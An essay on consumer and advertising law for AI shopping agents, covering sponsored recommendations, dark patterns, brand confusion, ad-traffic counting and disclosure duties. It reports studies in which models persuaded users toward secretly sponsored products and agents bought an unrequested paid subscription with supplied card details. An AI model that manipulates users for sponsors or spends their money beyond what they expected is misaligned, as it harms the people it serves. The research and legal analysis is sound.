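*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated an earlier test of whether chatbots recommend a sponsored product when their instructions gently encourage it. Across twelve models, the share of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17 percent for Phi-4-mini to 81 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. A short user request for a table removed most of them. In 1,000 paired trials on ten open-weight models, the sponsored recommendation disappeared in 465 pairs with the request and newly appeared in 6. Users can therefore partly protect themselves, but only if they suspect they need to.

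People may not notice the influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose products through either an ordinary search page or a chat with one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. The researchers secretly designated a fifth of the products as sponsored, and in one version they told the model to persuade people to choose them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which credits the work to Salvi and colleagues, reports that 2,012 participants chose eBooks across the two experiments. Active persuasion made people much more likely to pick a sponsored book than placement in search results did. When the researchers later let participants keep the book or take $1 instead, they found no significant drop in how many of the people persuaded by the model kept it.

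The second result makes it harder to prove that people ended up worse off. That matters less under the FTC's test, which counts people as injured if the deception led them to choose differently. A provider that sells influence over its agent's advice without telling users would have a weak defence, and the July 2026 proposal would weaken it further.

### Dark patterns tested on agents and people

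A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a cancel button that is hard to find. Experiments mostly suggest that these designs work on software too.

*DECEPTICON* (2025) compared how AI agents and 200 people responded to dark patterns in the same tasks, using both artificial pages and designs from real websites. The dark patterns succeeded on people in 31.0 percent of cases on the artificial pages and 33.4 percent on the real designs, and on agents in more than 70 percent of cases on both. They worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned more, so buyers can't count on the next generation of models to fix the problem.

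Tang and Chen (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 16 kinds of dark pattern and found that people and agents fail for different reasons. People give in through habit and mental shortcuts, while agents often don't recognise the trick, and even when they do, they tend to finish the task instead of protecting the user. Having a person supervise the agent helped, but supervisors focused too narrowly and found the work tiring. If a regulator relies on human approval as the safeguard, some tricks will probably still get past both the agent and its supervisor.

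Misleading an agent does the most harm when the agent spends the user's money. Nitu and colleagues asked agents to find and enter any competitions on their copy of a news site, and supplied invented card details in case the agents needed them. The site's competition was open only to people who bought a subscription. The agents running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bought one in all ten runs, and the Gemini agent did so in seven. In the other three, it did not recognise the offer as a competition. A provider could fairly reply that the user asked the agent to enter and gave it a card, but few people who ask an agent to enter competitions expect it to buy a newspaper subscription. Operator, which asks the user to confirm sensitive steps, refused the task.

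In the same experiment, none of the three models ever accepted a cookie banner full of pressure, including the claim that 97.3 percent of users had accepted, although they usually accepted an ordinary banner that blocked the page. Crude manipulation may trigger a model's defences where a quiet offer does not.

The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that impair people's ability to make free and informed decisions. This ban is hard to apply to a design that fools only software, because an agent need not be seen as making free decisions. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* proposes a rule that fits better. It would stop businesses from designing interfaces in a way that is likely to materially impair a digital assistant's ability to do its job. The rule would also cover hidden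 instructions, without requiring a false statement or a human reader. It is a model for legislators and is not yet binding.

### Whether agents free buyers from manipulation

In Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), the law professor Mark Bartholomew suggests that agents could help shoppers avoid being tricked by phrases like "trending now" or by prices ending in 99 cents. The law professor Lauren Willis disagrees. "If it's a tech war, the businesses are going to win," she told Bloomberg Law, and she would prefer rules for websites that resemble building codes.

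The evidence partly supports each view. Vague popularity claims and low-stock warnings, which shops constantly use on people, had an effect worth 4 percent of the price or less on all six models that Buecheler and colleagues compared, roughly as Bartholomew predicts. But specific endorsements worked well on several of the same models, and a simple change of phrasing badly misled GPT-4o. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, a second AI model rewrote one seller's product description after looking at competitors' sales. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the best one gained 23.6 points, even though the model was instructed not to invent features.

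Willis's side has a further advantage, because a trick that works on a model may work on everyone who uses it. Sellers can also test tricks on a model as often as they like, which is harder to do with people. But a provider can fix a weakness for all its users at once, which consumer education campaigns have not managed to do.

Much therefore depends on the provider's motives. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, Bartholomew and the law professor Samuel Becher worry that agents run by dominant shops will favour those shops' own products. They propose standardised disclosures of an agent's sources and affiliations, which outside auditors would check. In *Consumer Agents* (2026), the law professor Rory Van Loo traces the gap to the New Deal legislation of the 1930s, which he argues strengthened the unions that helped workers and the stockbrokers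 who helped investors but paid no attention to who might help consumers. This is a good reason to regulate agents as helpers with duties to their users, but it doesn't excuse sellers who lie to agents.

### Confusion about brands

Trademark law also depends on an imagined buyer. A trademark identifies a product's maker, and a rival infringes it by using a similar mark in a way likely to confuse buyers. IPWatchdog's *AI Chatbots and Trademark Confusion* (2026) states the difficulty in its subtitle, "No Human Means No Confusion, and No Confusion Means No Case".

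In the United States, trademark law could apply when a lookalike's listing misleads an agent into ordering the wrong brand. The federal trademark statute, the Lanham Act, covers uses that are likely "to cause confusion, or to cause mistake, or to deceive", and in 1962 Congress deleted words that had limited this to purchasers' confusion about where goods came from. An agent that orders the wrong brand has made a mistake in the plain sense of the word, whether or not software can be confused. But courts have developed the test around human buyers, so a judge would have to extend it to cover agents. Pane (2025) argues that the concept of the average consumer needs adapting for purchases that AI agents influence or make, and proposes amending the Lanham Act.

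Bird & Bird's *Agentic AI* suggests that if a user names a brand and the agent buys an imitation, the average consumer is probably the user, who may be confused only when the parcel arrives. In the United Kingdom, the Supreme Court's Iconix decision allows infringement claims over confusion after a sale, though other countries may differ. *Do we still need brands?* (Piron, 2026) likewise finds that human perception remains important after the purchase. But a user who opens the box and immediately spots the wrong name on the printer isn't confused. In that case only the agent has made a mistake, which is why the American wording could matter.

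A user who asks only for a printer under $200 has no brand in mind. The agent might treat brand names as evidence of quality or disregard them. Either way, a rival can cause little brand confusion unless its listing falsely names a manufacturer, and the ordinary rules on false advertising mostly cover that case.

Earlier cases about online shopping had already weakened the assumption that a buyer is a person comparing packages on a shelf. In *When Brand Distinctiveness is in the AI of the Beholder*, De Amstalden and Schafer point to two disputes over what Amazon showed people who searched for a brand it did not sell. The cosmetics maker Lush won in England in 2014. The watchmaker Multi Time Machine lost in the Ninth Circuit in 2015, because Amazon had clearly labelled the rival watches and a reasonable shopper would not have confused them. An agent may be less likely than a person to confuse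 products labelled that way, since it reads the maker's name as text and packaging matters less to it, but it would do worse if the seller put the wrong name in the data.

### Judging the sponsored printer listing

If the shop's public page carried the false claim about 10,000 customers, a regulator in the United States or the EU could act without knowing who read it. The user's own lawsuit needs proof that the claim influenced the purchase. A shopper can testify about that, but an agent's explanation of its choice may not give the real reason. A better test is to run the same model version on the same listing many times, with the false number in some runs and the true one in others, and shuffle the products' positions in case the agent favors the first result. If the agent buys the printer much more often with the false number, the claim influenced its choice. This only works if the provider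 can still run that version and someone saved the page as the agent received it.

If the claim was true and the shop labelled the listing, the seller probably did nothing wrong, even if the agent chose the printer mainly because it was near the top. The user may have a complaint against a provider that promised impartial comparisons.

The ink plan is a harder case. The shop showed the offer in large green type and the charge in small grey type, which could mislead an ordinary shopper, and a regulator could act against the page for that reason. The shop shouldn't escape that action because this visitor was software that read both lines. But if the user claims the $60 back, the log might show that the agent read the charge correctly and bought the printer anyway. In that case the type size didn't affect the purchase, and the user's better complaint is about what the agent did with accurate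 information.

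## Whether an agent's visit counts as an advertising view

The seller of the $180 printer paid the shop to put its listing near the top of the results. Even if the listing is accurate, the seller may object to paying for a visit in which only an AI agent encountered it. That complaint is about the seller's contract with the shop, and it depends on whether an advertisement that only software received counts as viewed.

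### What advertisers pay for

Online advertisers usually pay per thousand displays, per click or per sale. An advertiser paying for displays is buying the chance that people will look, and one paying for clicks is buying a sign that somebody was interested. If it pays per sale, it doesn't matter who looked, because the advertiser pays only after a buyer has paid. Disputes about agents are therefore sharpest over displays and weaker over sales.

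The industry calls one recorded display of an advertisement an impression. In 2014 the Media Rating Council (MRC), a U.S. body that accredits firms that measure advertising, defined an impression as viewable if at least half of the advertisement's pixels are on screen, in the browser tab the person is using, for one continuous second. The second starts only once half the pixels are in view, according to PPC Land's *The standard MRC viewability on Display Ads*. Video needs two continuous seconds, a threshold the MRC kept when it revised the guidelines, according to Daily Research News Online. For very large advertisements, 30 percent of the pixels is enough, according to PPC Land's *Viewability standards*.

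A banner advertisement counts as viewable even if nobody looks at it, for example because the person has left the room. AdExchanger's *Defining Viewability* quotes Sherrill Mane, then head of research at the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association, as saying that viewability means only "the opportunity to be seen". This is a fair-opportunity rule, like the rule about copyright notices on title pages. Advertisers who want more can ask for measures of attention, for which IAB and MRC (2025) issued joint guidelines.

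Some agents can pass the test because it measures pixels and seconds. Comet's Assistant works in a browser on the user's own computer, so a banner could easily stay on screen for a second while the model chooses its next click. An agent that fetches only a page's code does not generate an impression, because it never draws the banner and MRC requires the advertisement to have loaded and begun to appear. An agent that reads a data feed may receive no advertisement at all.

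### Removing software from the count

A display that passes the viewability test must also be valid. MRC's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) defines invalid traffic as traffic that fails certain quality criteria or otherwise isn't legitimate traffic that should be counted. Traffic can be invalid because it comes from bots or other non-human sources.

MRC divides invalid traffic into general and sophisticated kinds. Firms can use lists and routine checks to find general invalid traffic, such as known crawlers and browsers that cannot display images. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes more analysis to find and includes hijacked devices, hidden advertisements and bots posing as people. Accredited firms must remove known general invalid traffic from the counts that advertisers pay for. MRC strongly encourages them to look for the sophisticated kind too, but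 doesn't require it for basic accreditation.

An honest user's agent can produce invalid traffic, because the label doesn't imply wrongdoing. MRC (2025) avoids the word "fraud" because fraud implies an intent that firms can't always discern.

Read literally, the 2020 standards exclude agents, because agents are software and the standards list "automated browsing" among their examples of traffic to exclude. Two other provisions make that reading less certain. MRC exempts legitimate browsing through a virtual machine from its filter on data-centre traffic, and an agent running in the provider's data centre for a real shopper might qualify for that exemption. MRC also tells firms to preserve valid activity when it comes from the same device as invalid activity. A Comet user who reads reviews for ten minutes and then has the Assistant fill a basket produces both kinds of activity in one browser.

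In *2024 IVT Interim Updates*, a Media Rating Council memo, Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli (2024) told firms to report ad displays as unknown when they cannot tell whether the displays are valid.

In guidance dated July 8, 2026, MRC (2026) listed "human-involved" exposure through agents among the grey areas it still has to address, and called the problem "agentic validity". For now, its auditors continue to apply the 2020 standards. *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026) reports that MRC plans to publish the first part of its AI standards for comment in the first quarter of 2027 and the second by mid-2027.

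Much will depend on what "human-involved" means. A person who watches the agent work has the same opportunity to see a banner as any other visitor, but someone who leaves it to shop unattended has none, even though the purchase is just as much theirs.

### A campaign with $300 in dispute

Suppose a printer maker buys 1,000,000 ad displays on a news site at $5 per thousand, or $5,000 in all. It later learns that 60,000 of them, 6 percent, reached only agents. At the agreed price, those displays cost $300.

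If the contract excludes agents, the maker pays $4,700 and the site loses the other $300, although it served every page. The site might instead offer 60,000 more displays to people, which costs it little if it has unsold space. If agent displays count, the maker pays the full $5,000 for 940,000 displays to people, which raises its real price to about $5.32 per thousand.

Excluding agents protects the maker only as far as someone can detect them. If the measurement firm identifies 40,000 of the 60,000 displays, the maker gets $200 back and loses the other $100 without knowing it. The site loses money whenever the firm mistakes a person for an agent.

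MRC's standards are not law, so a judge would start with the contract. If it requires that ads be displayed to people, or adopts MRC's standards for valid traffic, the maker has the better claim to the $300. If it refers only to "viewable impressions", the site can argue that half the pixels were on screen for a second and that the parties agreed to nothing more. The maker can answer that the industry understands the phrase to exclude bots.

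The site would have a weak argument if it also relied on the Ninth Circuit's ruling that the user, not Perplexity, visits Amazon when Comet's Assistant shops there. The court was deciding who entered a computer, and a person can enter a site through software without any chance to see the page.

### When the agent buys the printer

Suppose 60 of the agents that received the banner then buy the maker's $180 printer, for $10,800 in sales. The site will say that the $300 brought in real customers. The maker can reply that it agreed to pay for displays to people, and that an agent is still software even if it buys a printer. The price per thousand never depended on sales, since the maker would have owed nothing extra if 60 human readers had bought the printer.

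The maker's reply is right about the contract, but if agents regularly buy after visiting and the site earns nothing from them, the site has good reason to block them.

The sales also don't prove that the banner worked. The agents may have chosen the printer for its price and reviews. In experiments on a copy of a news site, Nitu and colleagues found that agents never scrolled beyond two screens. A better test would show the printer banner on a random half of agent visits and a charity's banner on the other half. If both groups buy the same number of printers, the printer banner didn't increase sales.

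Clicks raise a similar problem. An agent comparing printers might open eight sponsored listings and buy from one. At $1 a click, seven sellers each pay $1 for a visit that led to no sale. People also click without buying, but they get tired sooner. Google treats clicks it identifies as non-human as invalid and doesn't bill advertisers for them. If that policy covered the agent's clicks, the seven sellers would pay nothing, but the eighth wouldn't pay for the click that led to its sale either.

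### Amazon's filters and Perplexity's eyeballs

In its complaint against Perplexity, which PPC Land quotes, Amazon said that its advertisers pay for people to see their advertisements, so it has to pay for engineering work to find and remove "non-human impressions" before billing them. Amazon also said that engineers had spent significant time working out how to distinguish Comet from ordinary customers.

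Much of that work was necessary because Comet identified itself as Chrome. If it had identified its agents openly, as Amazon demanded, a simple list would have been enough to filter out their ad displays. But shops can also use that identification to block agents, which gives providers a reason not to supply it.

According to Country News, Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep Amazon's customers off Comet, whose agents "don't have eyeballs" and so never see the advertising that fills Amazon's pages. This is a fair point about Amazon's motives, but it also supports the part of Amazon's complaint about costs. If agents don't see ads, advertisers shouldn't pay for ads displayed to them, and someone has to filter out those displays.

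Those costs look small beside the advertising revenue at stake. Amazon put its total economic and technological damages at well over $260,000. Its advertising revenue was $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Amazon denies that lost advertising explains the suit, but it would lose money if many customers stopped looking at its pages.

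### How much traffic comes from agents

Most published figures on automated traffic come from companies that sell bot-detection tools and benefit when the problem looks large. HUMAN Security, a cybersecurity firm, reported that automated traffic grew 23.51 percent in 2025 while human traffic grew 3.10 percent. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* quotes a HUMAN representative as saying that "about 2%" of the online traffic the firm observed came from agents.

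A ClickFortify blog post citing HUMAN's report gives the agents' share as about 1.7 percent of AI traffic, rather than of all traffic. If AI systems produced a tenth of all traffic, agents would account for about one visit in 600, not one in 50. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the report, supports the lower figure, describing agent traffic as a tiny percentage of the total. HUMAN also found that agent traffic had grown 7,851 percent in a year, but percentage growth can be very large when the starting amount is very small.

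The Current reports in an opinion article that 77 percent of the agent activity HUMAN observed in 2025 was on product and search pages, and 2.3 percent reached checkout. Shops sell many of their sponsored positions on product and search pages, so agents may affect their advertising more than the overall share suggests.

DataDome, another bot-detection company, counted nearly 8 billion agent requests on its network between the start of 2026 and late March. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) cautions that the volume of traffic is a poor measure of its value. One page visit can involve many requests. None of these companies' figures shows how many paid displays reached agents, which a judge would need to know to settle the dispute over the $300.

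There is less evidence about clicking. In MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic*, DoubleVerify, which sells ad verification to advertisers, said that agents may click on the wrong part of a page, or fail to complete a purchase because a shop doesn't support the necessary protocol. Both can distort the counts of clicks and displays. The company also said that an ad that a legitimate agent identifies may count as a valid impression even if no person sees it. Yet in November 2025 it announced agent reports that put sessions by Comet's Assistant and OpenAI's Atlas browser in the same group as types of invalid traffic, according to New Digital Age.

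Advertisers also have reason to doubt existing filters. Adalytics, an advertising-technology company with an interest in finding faults, observed major brands' advertisements going to bots in data centres for years, including bots that openly identified themselves. That alone doesn't prove that the brands paid for those displays, because measurement firms can remove a display from the bill after a site has served it.

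### Excluding, counting separately or charging by sale

Excluding agent visits is the option closest to MRC's current standards, and it gives advertisers the human views most of them think they are buying. But sites then earn nothing for serving agents, even agents that make purchases.

Sites could instead count agent visits separately and charge a different price for them. AdExchanger's *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human* argues for this, calling "invalid traffic" too blunt a term for trusted agents acting for real people. At $2 per thousand, the 60,000 agent displays would cost the printer maker $120, for a total of $4,820, and the site would give up $180. Some of this reporting already exists. Google's *Description of Methodology* includes invalid impressions among its accredited counts, and MRC encourages firms to report known bots that have a publisher's permission as a separate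 group.

Separate counting works only if agents identify themselves, and a law could eventually require some of them to. A bill introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026 would make "stealth" AI crawlers disclose their identity and purpose to the sites they visit, according to Digiday's *AI advertising's measurement problem is really a governance problem*. Such a law might not cover an agent shopping for one person. The parties would also have to agree on a price without knowing how often an advertisement changes an agent's choice.

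Charging by sale removes the need to decide whether a person or an agent saw the ad. If the maker paid a 3 percent commission on the 60 printers, the site would earn $324, slightly more than the disputed $300. But the site would earn less if the printer sold badly because it was poor or overpriced, and charging by sale doesn't work for advertisers who only want people to remember a brand.

Disputes over whether a person or an agent saw an ad would also become disputes over who caused the sale. The IAB addressed the question of who caused a sale on November 12, 2026, with a framework that labels each sale Human-Owned, AI-Assisted or AI-Executed, depending on whether people or software created the interest, chose the product and paid. Rijo (2026), in *AI-shaped sales often get credited to search and direct, IAB warns*, explains that the framework sets out who may claim a role in a sale and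 what evidence each claim needs, but assigns no percentages of credit. AI companies hold much of that evidence in their systems and don't yet disclose it. Some of them now sell advertising, so they would be supplying the evidence of their own effectiveness.

The printer listing is an easier case than the banner because the advertisement and the purchase are in the same shop. The shop's own records show whether the agent opened the sponsored listing and placed the $180 order, so a commission would need no data from the provider. A news site usually can't see what the agent bought elsewhere, so a separate price for agent displays is more practical there.

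## Whether telling the agent satisfies a duty to inform the user

Advertisers and websites can settle by contract whether an agent's visit counts, but a shop has less freedom over what it tells its customers because legislators have fixed much of it. Before taking the order for the $180 printer, the shop has to disclose that the ink plan costs $12 a month once the free 30 days end. If the shop tells the agent and the agent doesn't tell the user, a court has to decide whether the shop has met its duty.

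### What a duty to inform consists of

A disclosure duty usually fixes what the seller must disclose, when, how prominently and to whom. The requirements on content and timing are fairly easy to apply to AI agents, since a shop can give software the same facts at the same time as it would a person. Prominence is harder to apply when the agent reads a page's code. The recipient is the most difficult element, because the rules require disclosure to "the consumer", which in EU law means a natural person.

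The answer therefore depends heavily on how the duty is worded. A duty to "provide" information or "make it available" is a fair-opportunity rule. Read literally, a duty to make a person "aware" or to get their informed consent is an actual-perception rule. The same law often contains both kinds of duty.

### Information before an online order in the EU

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 lists what a trader must tell a consumer before an online contract binds them, including the total price, the cost per billing period of a subscription, the contract's duration and the conditions for ending it. The trader must either give the consumer this information or make it available in a way that suits the means of communication. In a dispute, the trader must prove that it did so.

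None of this requires the consumer to read anything, but the Court of Justice has been strict about how the information must reach them. In Content Services (2012), a business emailed its customers a link to the required information. The Court held that the business had not "given" the information and the customers had not "received" it, because they had to click to get it. In BAWAG (2017), an Austrian bank put notices in a mailbox inside its online banking site. The Court held that this was enough only if customers could store the notices unchanged and the bank also actively drew attention to them, for example by writing to an address the customer ordinarily used, other than one the bank had assigned on its own site.

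Both cases concerned other directives, so they are only a guide. By their reasoning, a shop that states the monthly charge on its ordinary order page has probably made that information available, because the user chose to shop through software that reads such pages. The shop's position is weaker if the agent buys through a data feed that has no field for subscriptions, because the shop has then not disclosed the charge to anyone. The directive shortens the list of required information for media with little space or time, but the total price and the contract's duration stay on it, so the shop can't use the format as an excuse.

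### The order button

The directive is stricter when an online order costs money. Directly before the consumer places the order, the trader must make them "aware in a clear and prominent manner" of the price, the duration and a few other essentials. The trader must also ensure that the consumer "explicitly acknowledges" the obligation to pay. If placing the order involves a button, its label may contain only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase.

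The Court of Justice reads this literally. In Fuhrmann-2 (2022), a customer reserved four hotel rooms on Booking.com by clicking a German button that meant "complete booking". The customer never turned up, and the hotel claimed €2,240. The Court held that only the words on the button mattered, whatever the rest of the page made clear. In Conny (2024), it applied the rule to a fee that the customer would owe only if a later condition was met. A charge that starts only if the customer keeps the ink plan beyond 30 days looks similar.

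If only a person can acknowledge the obligation, an agent's click never satisfies the rule, and the order doesn't bind the user. A shop may not know that an agent placed an order, and the customer would be free to refuse to honor it. It would then make sense for shops to block every agent they could detect.

A court could instead treat the agent's click as the user's acknowledgement. This is easy to accept for the printer, because the user asked for a purchase and knew that it would cost money, so there was no accidental payment for the rule to prevent. But the user did not know that the ink plan involved further payments, and the button would not have revealed them even to a person, because the monthly price belongs in the text just before it. A court could therefore accept the agent's click as an acknowledgement and still find that the shop never made the user aware of the $12. The consequences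 would be milder, because the directive releases the consumer from the contract only when the trader breaks the rule on acknowledgement and the button. National law decides what follows from a failure to make the consumer aware.

Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, considers it unresolved whether an agent can acknowledge a payment on the consumer's behalf or whether a person must confirm it separately. Busch adds that agents ordering through an API, a direct connection between two programs, never encounter a button, which makes compliance with rules about screens "structurally impossible". This is slightly overstated for the order button, because the directive prescribes the label only where placing the order involves a button "or a similar function". Otherwise the trader still needs an explicit acknowledgement, which a mandatory field in the order message might supply.

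### "Clear and conspicuous" in the United States

The main federal law on online subscriptions is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010. It covers offers in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay, and the ink plan is one of these. The seller must do three things:

- provide text that "clearly and conspicuously" discloses all material terms before it obtains the customer's billing information;
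- obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging;
- offer a simple way to stop the charges.

The duty to provide text concerns the seller's conduct. In its endorsement guides, the FTC defines a clear and conspicuous disclosure as one that ordinary consumers would find difficult to miss and easy to understand. The shop's page would probably break this imagined-reader rule, because the monthly charge is in small grey type.

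Timing alone can decide a case. In September 2025 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms of its Prime subscription. Amazon settled days later for $2.5 billion. Sellers must still disclose the terms before asking for billing details when an agent signs up for a customer, and the agent's log might be a more exact record of the order than the customer's memory.

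An agent's click may well be express consent, but informed consent is much harder to apply to an agent because it depends on what the user knew. The shop has to argue that the user was informed through the agent, which is hard to accept if the agent did not report the charge. But the user chose to rely on the agent, and a shop that displayed the charge properly cannot check what the agent reports. A court that refuses to accept the agent's consent is in effect requiring the shop to contact the user directly.

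The FTC wrote more detailed subscription rules in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. ROSCA and the state laws still apply. California's law defines "clear and conspicuous" by appearance, as type that is larger than the surrounding text, in a contrasting font or colour, or set off by marks that call attention to it. A data feed has no visual formatting, so a shop that sells through one can't comply literally, however plainly it states the price.

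### Whom the seller should have to tell

The simplest rule would be that telling the agent is enough. Sellers would like it because they could use one process for every buyer. Many users would like it too, since someone who delegates the purchase of a printer doesn't want to read about its dimensions and the seller's postal address. But a bad agent, or one whose provider takes money from sellers, could keep any fact from its user, and the seller would have done nothing wrong.

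A legislator could let sellers inform the agent but require the agent to pass the key facts on to the user. The duty to pass them on would fall on the agent's provider, which designs the software and can test what it reports. The law would also have to list the key facts, because an agent that passed on everything would leave the user with the same fine print to read. Evidence of what the user was told would be split between the shop and the provider. If the user complained that nobody mentioned the $12, the shop would produce the record it sent to the agent, the provider would produce the agent's summary, and the dispute would be over whether "includes an ink subscription" was enough to inform the user.

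The remaining option is to require the seller to tell the user directly, by email or through a confirmation screen that the agent can't dismiss. This gives the best assurance that a person had the chance to see the charge, but it is also the most annoying option. If every purchase produced a confirmation, users would soon approve purchases without reading the details. Human supervision was an imperfect safeguard in Tang and Chen's experiments on dark patterns.

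Busch suggests varying the rule with the person's role. Where the user reviews and confirms each purchase, ordinary disclosure at that point may be enough. Where the agent buys on its own within preset limits, the law would need stronger requirements for the agent's design, perhaps with compulsory human confirmation above a certain value or for certain products. That seems right, but the value at checkout is a poor test for when to require confirmation. The ink plan costs nothing on the day of purchase, yet a user who keeps it for a year after the trial pays $144 for ink on top of the $180 printer. A threshold based on the order's value would miss that later cost. It would be better to require confirmation for any commitment to future payments, which is rare enough in ordinary shopping that people might still read the request.

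### Writing disclosures for machines

In *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law*, a March 2026 post on the Oxford Business Law Blog, Busch argues that the law should require sellers to give agents more information than they give people. Critics of disclosure rules have long complained that people can't absorb all the information EU law makes sellers provide, but an agent can go through a long record and pick out what its user cares about, such as repair options or running costs. Earlier proposals for personalised disclosure relied on sellers or regulators to tailor the information, whereas here the consumer's own agent would do it.

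Busch considers the opposite policy, which would relax the duties because agents can find reviews, tests and expert reports. The objection is that whether consumers were properly informed would then depend on the quality of their agents, which many people can't judge. Busch prefers detailed, structured information and cites two EU laws that already move in this direction. The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish their terms in a machine-readable format. The digital product passport will hold data on the materials, manufacture and repair of various products, and becomes compulsory in stages between 2026 and 2030.

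The worry about unequal agents applies to Busch's proposal too. A long record of running costs is useful only to buyers whose agents can read it and do the calculations. If legislators add the machine version and leave the page for people unchanged, buyers without a good agent are no worse off than now. If legislators let sellers shorten the page in exchange, those buyers lose information for everyone else's convenience. Arbel (2022), a law professor at Alabama, raised related concerns about software that reads contracts for consumers. Firms might offer worse terms to people who don't use it, or word their contracts to mislead it. Arbel urged policymakers not to respond to such tools by hastily expanding consumers' duty to read.

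Filtering is also a weak point. An agent that leaves out whatever it considers irrelevant will sometimes leave out the $12 charge, because the user asked for a cheap printer and never mentioned subscriptions. A short list of facts that agents may never filter out would fix this, but giving them more data would not. The EU's order rule already supplies most of that list, since it requires special prominence for the price and the duration.

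Sellers also need somewhere to put the information. Busch proposes "compliance by protocol", meaning that the technical standards through which agents and shops communicate would contain the legally required items. One such standard is the Universal Commerce Protocol. If it had a compulsory field for recurring charges, a shop could not complete the sale of the ink plan without filling it in. Busch's example is a "withdrawal API" to match the button that EU law now requires for cancelling online contracts. But Busch expects this to work only once it is clearer which standards will win, so for now the order page remains the main place for disclosure. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or commented on the series in which the paper appeared, although the views in it are Busch's own.)

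### What happened when software began to read company reports

American listed companies have written for machine readers for years. Investment funds use software to download the reports companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and score the wording as good or bad news. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2023) studies how companies reacted.

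They used the SEC's server logs from 2003 to 2016 to estimate how many downloads of each company's reports came from software. They counted an internet address as a machine if it fetched the reports of more than 50 companies in a day. By that measure, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78 percent of the total. They then scored each report on how easily software could process it, for example, whether a program could separate the tables from the text. Companies that could expect more machine readers filed reports that were easier to process. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in the score. Downloads by people showed no comparable relationship.

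The companies also changed their wording. Until 2011, software often measured tone with a general dictionary that counted words such as "liability" as negative, though they are neutral in accounting. That year two finance professors, Loughran and McDonald, published a list of words that are negative in a financial context. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on words from the new list, relative to words that only the general dictionary treats as negative. They had shown no such pattern before. Better business results are unlikely to explain the change, because they should have reduced both kinds of negative word. Companies made a similar adjustment after Google released the language model BERT in 2018. Managers also changed how they sounded on calls with investors once software could rate the emotion in their voices.

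Blankespoor (2019) found that companies published more figures in the notes to their accounts once the SEC made them label those figures for software. *Bloated Disclosures*, by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, found that a GPT model's summaries of company reports were far shorter than the originals and more strongly positive or negative in tone. Relying on agents to pass information on is therefore risky, since a seller's slightly positive description could reach the user as a strongly positive one.

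The difference between figures and prose matters for consumer law. Companies responded to software readers by publishing figures in a more usable form, but also by slanting their descriptions. Legislators should therefore want sellers to state the monthly charge in a fixed field. A seller could still enter a false figure there, but couldn't word it to sway a model. Shops may be more likely than listed companies to slant the rest of what they publish, because a false filing can bring ruinous lawsuits from investors, while few buyers would sue over $60 of ink.

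### What regulators have said about agents

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 9, 2026) covers agents that businesses use to deal with customers, for instance to process refunds. A business is as responsible for such an agent as for an employee, even if another company built it. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes that the guidance isn't legally binding. However, HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that the CMA can directly enforce the law behind it, with fines of up to 10 percent of a business's worldwide turnover.

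The guidance helps with what a provider should tell its user, because the provider is itself a business with a customer, but it doesn't deal with a shop that has to inform a customer's own agent. In one of the CMA's examples, a comparison service uses an agent to find the cheapest matching deals. The service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers, and should present important information clearly and prominently. On that approach, a provider whose agent recommends the printer to a British user should mention the monthly charge. The guidance therefore gives regulators some basis, without new legislation, for requiring providers to pass facts on to users, at least where the agent reports before buying.

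In the EU, the obvious place for such rules is the Digital Fairness Act, proposed in November 2026. Busch had urged the Commission in July to use it to clarify whether an agent can acknowledge a payment. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists dark patterns, influencer marketing, addictive design and fairness in contracts among its main subjects. A companion proposal would amend the Consumer Rights Directive to reduce the administrative burden on traders. On its *Digital Fairness Act* page, written before the proposal, the European Parliament expected the Commission to review some of the information that traders must give consumers. Fewer duties might be good for people who skip the information anyway, but reducing them is in tension with Busch's argument that agents could use more of it.

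The Act is still a proposal. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, breaking its new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, and in some cross-border cases the Commission could fine a business up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force.

### The ink plan's renewal notice

Suppose that a week before the free period ends, the shop sends a message saying the plan will cost $12 a month unless the customer cancels. It sends the message only to the agent, through the connection the agent used to order. The agent files it and does nothing else.

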